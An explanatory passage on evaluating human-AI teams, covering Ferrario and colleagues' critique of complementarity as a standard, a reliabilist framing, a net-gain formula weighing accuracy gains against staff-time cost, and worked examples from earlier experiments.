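The study covered 3,466 hours of work, far more than most experiments on human-AI teams. In a follow-up without AI, the researchers found signs that working with the more cautious version had harmed annotators' own skills. If that also happens in other jobs, the gap between human and AI accuracy can change over time even when the AI stays the same.

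### Whether complementarity should be the test

In January 2026, Ferrario and colleagues argued that complementarity is the wrong overall standard for judging human-AI teams. They object that it is a yes-or-no measure of relative accuracy available only after the fact, lacks a clear theoretical basis, and can hide poor results for particular groups of people. It also produces odd results in extreme cases. No team can beat an AI that never makes a mistake, so a person who always follows such an AI will be perfectly reliable and never achieve complementarity. The newest models are close to that extreme on law-school questions.

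One proposal is to treat complementarity, where a team does better than either the person or the AI alone, as one piece of evidence about whether a whole decision process is reliable. That process includes the person, the AI and the rules for combining their judgements. The idea comes from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true answers. A patient can't know whether a particular diagnosis is right, but can have good reason to accept it if the process has a strong record. Past complementarity would strengthen that record, as would proper validation, trained staff and careful monitoring. The record would be weaker evidence if the AI or the kinds of case changed.

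They also want researchers to weigh the gain against its cost:

net gain = gain over the better member − λ × cost

If the extra work is measured in minutes of staff time, λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement per minute that the institution would accept. Ferrario and colleagues suggest setting λ through existing policy, comparison with similar decisions, or consultation with the people affected. They describe a forensic laboratory in which an expert and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Combining them brings a small gain, but each extra check takes the expert's time and needs documentation that will survive cross-examination, so the laboratory may reasonably decide that the gain isn't worth it.

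The formula makes the advantage of dividing work easier to see. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the reported accuracies imply that the AI passed on about one image in six. Per 100 images, people would label about 17 and the team would get about four more right than the AI alone, or one extra correct answer for every four images a person labelled. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, people read every review and the team got five more right per 100 than the AI alone, or one extra correct answer for every 20 reviews read. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show which method is better. But an institution that wanted at least one extra correct answer for every ten cases a person handled would accept the first result and reject the second, even though the second team gained more per 100 cases.

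Ferrario and colleagues provide a reporting checklist that includes the accuracy of the person, the AI and the team, the size and stability of any gain, its cost, and what should trigger a new evaluation. They don't say exactly how to weigh these items, so two hospitals could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The choice of λ could also decide the result, and they say institutions should publish the value they choose and their reasons for it so that others can challenge them.

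They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would then aim for the measure itself. An organisation could meet the requirement by choosing an AI that matches its staff's accuracy, even if a better AI would lead to fewer errors. Suppose a hospital's doctors are 80% accurate and it can buy an AI that is 95% accurate, but the doctors lower the team's accuracy to 93%. If the hospital bought an 80% accurate AI instead, the team might reach about 85%. That team would meet the requirement but make more than twice as many errors as the team with the better AI.
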